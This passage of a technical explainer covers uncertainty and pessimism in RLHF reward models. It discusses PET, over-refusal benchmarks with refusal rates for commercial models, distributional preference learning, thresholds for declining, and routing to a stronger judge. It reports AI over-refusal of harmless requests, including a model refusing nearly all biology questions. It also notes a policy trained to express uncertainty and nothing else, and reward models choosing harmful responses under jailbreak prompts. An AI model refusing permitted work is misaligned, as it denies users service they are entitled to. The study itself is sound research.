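Too much pessimism can lower quality by itself, as the minimum rule did in most of the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is a common source of excess pessimism. Because the penalty depends only on distance from the reference model, it excludes good policies far from that model along with bad ones. Adding it to a reward that is already pessimistic penalizes the policy twice.

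Suppose the reference model gives a conventional answer 100 times as often as an unusual one. The reward model scores the conventional answer 2 and the unusual one 6, and the unusual one is better. An uncertainty penalty takes 3 points off the unusual answer. With that penalty alone, a policy that maximises reward always gives the unusual answer, because its reduced score of 3 is still higher than 2. With only a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the optimal policy gives the unusual answer about 35% of the time. With both penalties, that share drops below 3%.

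Their remedy, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), puts all the caution into the reward model and drops the KL penalty. After ordinary training, PET fine-tunes the reward model r to minimise

(average r of best-of-n responses − average r of reference responses) + w · L(r)

Here L(r) is the usual loss on the preference data, and w sets its weight. At each step, PET runs best-of-n sampling with the current reward model and lowers the chosen response's score relative to a reference response. L(r) stops the scores from falling where the data contradict the change. In the earlier example with 99 comparisons about politeness and none about code, PET could lower the value of code without increasing L(r), but lowering the value of politeness would increase it. PET therefore penalises uncertain responses without calculating u.

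Training a policy and a reward model against each other is usually unstable. PET avoids this by training only the reward model. The policy needs no training because best-of-n sampling with the current reward model gives the highest average score under that model of any best-of-n policy with the same n and starting model. Xu, Kang and colleagues prove that the resulting best-of-n policy is nearly as good as any other policy that the data cover well, assuming the reward model can represent the true reward. The bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

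They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts with 1-billion-parameter models. Another language model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones. The table gives the win rate for policies trained with PPO and, in brackets, their KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
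| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered performance by almost five points, which supports the argument that using both penalizes the policy twice. But the best policy trained with PET was only 0.6 points ahead of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so the KL penalty alone ruled out little improvement on this task. In best-of-n sampling, which had no KL penalty, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples.

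The gain from policy training was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO, the best alternative. The score was the likelihood of positive sentiment according to the same model that had labelled the training data, so it was the true reward. This task favours policies that move far from the reference model, because the score depends only on how positive a review is. How much a policy loses by staying close to the reference model therefore depends on whether much better answers exist far from it, and for summaries there seem to have been few.

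### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal usually happens when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", where the word "kill" can trigger a refusal even though the question is about a video game. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain prompts of this kind and measure the share that a model refuses.

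Refusals are hard to identify automatically. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" is easy, but it misses refusals worded differently and counts answers that merely open with an apology. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier misses over-refusals, because refusing a harmless question is safe and the classifier correctly labels it so. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. OR-Bench's instructions, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) adopts, distinguish direct answers from direct refusals and from indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question, and both kinds of refusal count against the model.

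*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran several of these benchmarks on six commercial models in August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, and a response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The table gives refusal rates in percent. The first three benchmarks contain prompts that their makers labelled harmless, while HarmBench contains harmful ones.

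| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, counting blocked prompts | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

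XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models, but they still refuse many harmless prompts on newer benchmarks. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Opus 5 fits this pattern only if we count the prompts that Anthropic's separate classifier blocked before or during the answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, that classifier blocked almost three-quarters of the harmless prompts that went unanswered, so retraining only the model would leave most of the problem in place.

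The measured refusal rate also depends on the scoring method. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by a search for refusal phrases and 20.9% by the judges. The search overcounted because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It undercounted for Opus 5, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 refuses in a conversational tone.

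Developers' own tests can give much lower refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects and Fable 5.1 refused none. Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers and on its own prompts, which were evidently easier than FalseReject's. Fable 5.1 also shows a small version of the usual trade-off. With the instructions it receives on Claude.ai, its share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.7% to 99.5%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose, from 0% to 0.34%.

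Over-refusal rates can be far higher for other kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that listen to audio, found that Gemini 2.5 had the highest average rate, at 66.2%. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background, so some of these refusals came from missing context.

None of these rates measures how much over-refusal comes from reward-model uncertainty. The benchmarks record prompts and responses, so they measure the combined effect of safety training and filters. Research on the causes of over-refusal and ways to reduce it has also focused on other factors. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies models' internal representations and how they change in training. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a reward model's score with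 a second reward, from GPT-5 mini, for not refusing. To measure how much an uncertainty penalty or gate contributes to over-refusal, a developer would have to compare refusal rates on the same harmless prompts with and without it.

### Who bears the cost

A gate based on epistemic uncertainty would be most likely to wrongly stop requests from people whose requests are rare in the preference data. Suppose 95% of a service's prompts are in English and 5% are in another language. A gate that wrongly stops 0.5% of the English prompts and 10.5% of the others has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. Yet prompts in the other language are 21 times as likely to be wrongly stopped, and they account for more than half of all false alarms.

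These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, since translation alone raised the energy score of the reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested. An average across languages can hide the effect. Anthropic's refusal rates, for example, pool seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. If each language had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's refusal rate of 0.34% could mean 0.34% in every language, or 2.4% in one and none in the rest.

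A refusal rate that is low across all users can still mean a complete loss of service for a biologist. Specialists already face this problem with another kind of caution. When Claude Fable 5 declined a task, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in a general test by Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

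Developers knowingly accept some loss of helpfulness. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger hacking skills, and expects its classifiers to still block some benign work, though less than they did for Fable 5 at launch. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they cause friction for benign users.

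These filters react to dangerous subjects. An uncertainty gate would burden specialists for a different reason, because few annotators can compare two answers on a topic like protein folding, and the reward model is therefore likely to be uncertain about them. The gate could stop questions in harmless but obscure fields that a topic filter would let through.

### Disagreement is not ignorance

People with minority preferences face a different problem, which more data would not solve. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. With a reward model trained on their choices, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

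Suppose that mentioning the grant annoys each high-income student by 1 point and benefits each low-income student by 20 points, and that 80% of users are high-income. Mentioning it produces an average net benefit of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so the data don't show the size of the benefit to low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of being preferred to another answer. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

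The students' income is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see. Their method, distributional preference learning, at least shows where hidden context matters. In one version, the reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. When people prefer response a to response b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²))

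where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a response wins and loses less predictably than its mean would suggest, the loss is lower when its standard deviation is large. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that this spread measures disagreement, not uncertainty from limited data.

The method was tested on Anthropic's preference data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the criterion each annotator had used. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated reward for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and 77% for one trained only on harmlessness comparisons. The figure fell to 53% for a model trained on both, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

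The spread can also help against jailbreaks that set helpfulness against harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave reward models a safe and a harmful response to each of a set of jailbreak prompts. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A second version of their method gives each possible reward value its own probability. It preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when they scored responses by the mean reward, but only 13.4% when they used a very pessimistic score, the reward's 1% quantile. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They did not measure over-refusal or train a policy, and tested only how reward models choose between two given responses.

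So penalising disagreement can be useful when one side of the disagreement is about harm. In the Pell Grant case, the penalty's effect depends on the reference point, as it did for the robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested. A policy that maximises only the worst-case reward leaves the grant out if the reward for leaving it out is set to zero for everyone, and mentions it if the reward for mentioning it is set to zero instead.

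When users disagree, it is better to find the hidden context or serve both groups. The chatbot could ask whether the student needs financial aid, or mention the grant in one line that others can skip. More labels from the same mix of users would only confirm the disagreement. When the variance comes from ignorance instead, new labels or a better judge can remove it, and caution is needed only until then.

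### When declining is worth it

Whether to decline depends on two costs. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request and R the cost of declining a harmless one, and suppose the other two outcomes cost nothing. If the probability of harm is p, answering has an expected cost of pH and declining has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Declining is therefore better when pH > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

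p > R/(R + H)

Let H be the loss from a harmful answer and R the loss from refusing a harmless request. If H and R are equal, the policy should decline only when harm is more likely than not. If H is 10 times R, it should decline when the probability of harm is above about 9%, and if H is 100 times R, above about 1%. The same rule applies to unreliable answers if H is the loss from a wrong answer and R the loss from withholding a right one.

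The rule can justify many false alarms. In the earlier base-rate example, only about 8% of the prompts the detector flagged were attacks. Declining all of them is still right if harm is 100 times as bad as a refusal, because 8% is well above the resulting threshold of 1%, but it is wrong if harm is only 10 times as bad.

A refusal may also prevent only part of the harm, since the user can reword the request or find the answer elsewhere. If it prevents a fraction a of the harm, the threshold becomes R/(R + aH). When H is 100 times R and a is one-tenth, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%.

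The rule needs a probability of harm, and a reward model's uncertainty isn't one. Suppose a gate declines every prompt with high uncertainty. It receives 1,000 unusual prompts, 3 of them harmful, and 1,000 fluent prompts with plausible excuses, 30 of them harmful. The unusual prompts have high uncertainty and the fluent ones don't. The table gives the total losses for R = 1 and H = 100.

| Approach | Unusual prompts | Fluent prompts | Total |
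|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 300 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Decline when uncertain | 997 | 3,000 | 3,997 |
| Decline when p exceeds 1% | 300 | 970 | 1,270 |

The uncertainty gate does worse than no gate because it blocks the prompts that the policy should answer and lets through the ones it should decline.

Even when a score is meant to be a probability, a small error in it can lead to the wrong decision. A prompt with a true risk of 0.2% and an estimated risk of 2% gets a refusal, which has about five times the expected loss of answering. A prompt with a true risk of 5% and an estimated risk of 0.5% gets an answer, which has about five times the expected loss of refusing. The best-calibrated of the five guard models in the earlier table had an average calibration error of 8.75 percentage points, almost nine times the 1% threshold. The average doesn't show whether the error is smaller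 for prompts near the threshold, though it may be.

A developer can correct the scale by labelling a sample of prompts at each level of uncertainty and counting the harmful ones. This takes many labels when harm is rare. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 prompts typically gives an estimate between 0.4% and 1.6%, which is too imprecise to show whether the harm rate is above or below a 1% threshold.

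### Asking a stronger judge

When a score is uncertain, a developer can spend more compute to get a better one instead of applying a penalty. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a fast preference model for most comparisons and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. An excellent but unfamiliar answer can then receive a high reward, whereas a penalty would lower its score.

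Their preference model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts which is better, so the free constant C(x) never arises. It is based on Llama 3.1 8B and learned from 6,766 comparisons. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, and its uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

This resembles the formula for the Bayesian linear head, with Σ in place of H⁻¹, but φ consists of cosines of the pair's internal representation, so its entries are bounded. u is meant to rise with distance from the training data, a property that ordinary ensembles lack. Xu, Lu and colleagues route by u alone because a judge can help with epistemic uncertainty but can do little about a real difference in taste.

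They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks. RM-Bench is harder because its makers designed it to expose biases towards particular styles.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
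| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge captured 86% of the judge's advantage on RewardBench, and sending the most uncertain 44.1% captured 69% on RM-Bench. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate than random routing at equal running time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

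Uncertainty achieved this despite being only weakly correlated with accuracy. Xu, Lu and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.21 and −0.23 on the two benchmarks. A wrong routing decision results in one unnecessary call or one missed correction, which is much less harmful than wrongly refusing a user.

On RewardBench's safety questions, routing by uncertainty did worse than random routing at the highest call rate, scoring 90.0% against 91.6%. This may be because the preference model was confident about many of the safety pairs it got wrong, so they were never sent to the judge. On RM-Bench's safety questions, however, routing by uncertainty did better, with 92.7% against 91.6%.

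The benefit for trained policies was small. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons when training used no judge and 29.8% when uncertainty routing sent 18.3% of the pairs to the judge. It won 28.5% when almost the same share was chosen at random. On MT-Bench, another test, sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge worked as well as the best uncertainty setting. The method also treats the judge's verdicts as almost certain, so any bias in the judge passes to the policy.

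### Labels, questions and partial answers

Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest also sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, which would add responses that only the policy produces to the preference data. This may not help, since Gleave and Irving found no advantage in choosing which comparisons to label by uncertainty rather than at random. A developer can also collect labels directly from neglected groups, without estimating uncertainty. In the simple Bayesian linear head example, three comparisons halved the uncertainty about code, but cutting it to a tenth would take 99. The first few hundred comparisons in a neglected language might therefore help more than the same number added to English.

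Asking for clarification suits requests where the missing information is about the user. If one question reduces helpfulness a tenth as much as a refusal and always reveals whether the request is harmful, then with H at 100 times R, asking is the best choice whenever the probability of harm is between 0.1% and 90%. Real questions are less conclusive because users may lie. A student has no reason to lie about needing financial aid, but the supposed forensics expert in the earlier example would repeat the cover story. Training a policy to ask also needs care, since the experiments with UCPO showed that a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty can teach a policy to do nothing else.

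A partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose it gives a harmless user 70% of the benefit of a full answer and a harmful user 5% of the help. Let R be the loss from refusing a harmless user and H the harm from fully helping a harmful one. If H is 100 times R and there is a 2% chance that the user is harmful, the expected loss is 2R for a full answer, 0.98R for a refusal and about 0.39R for a partial answer. Under these assumptions, the partial answer is the best of the three whenever that chance is between 0.3% and 12%, so a developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk.

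Over-refusal benchmarks can discourage partial answers. OR-Bench classifies a flat "no" as a direct refusal and an answer that offers a safe alternative as an indirect one. The five-step scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* is fairer, because it places a limited answer with a useful alternative one step below full help, and a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation at the bottom. Handing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, is another kind of partial answer.

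Partial answers can still give away harmful information. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Under Anthropic's deliberately strict grading, many such responses counted as harmful, even though many also discouraged drug use. A doctor working with addicted patients might call the same response good care, so the 5% in the calculation above is open to disagreement.
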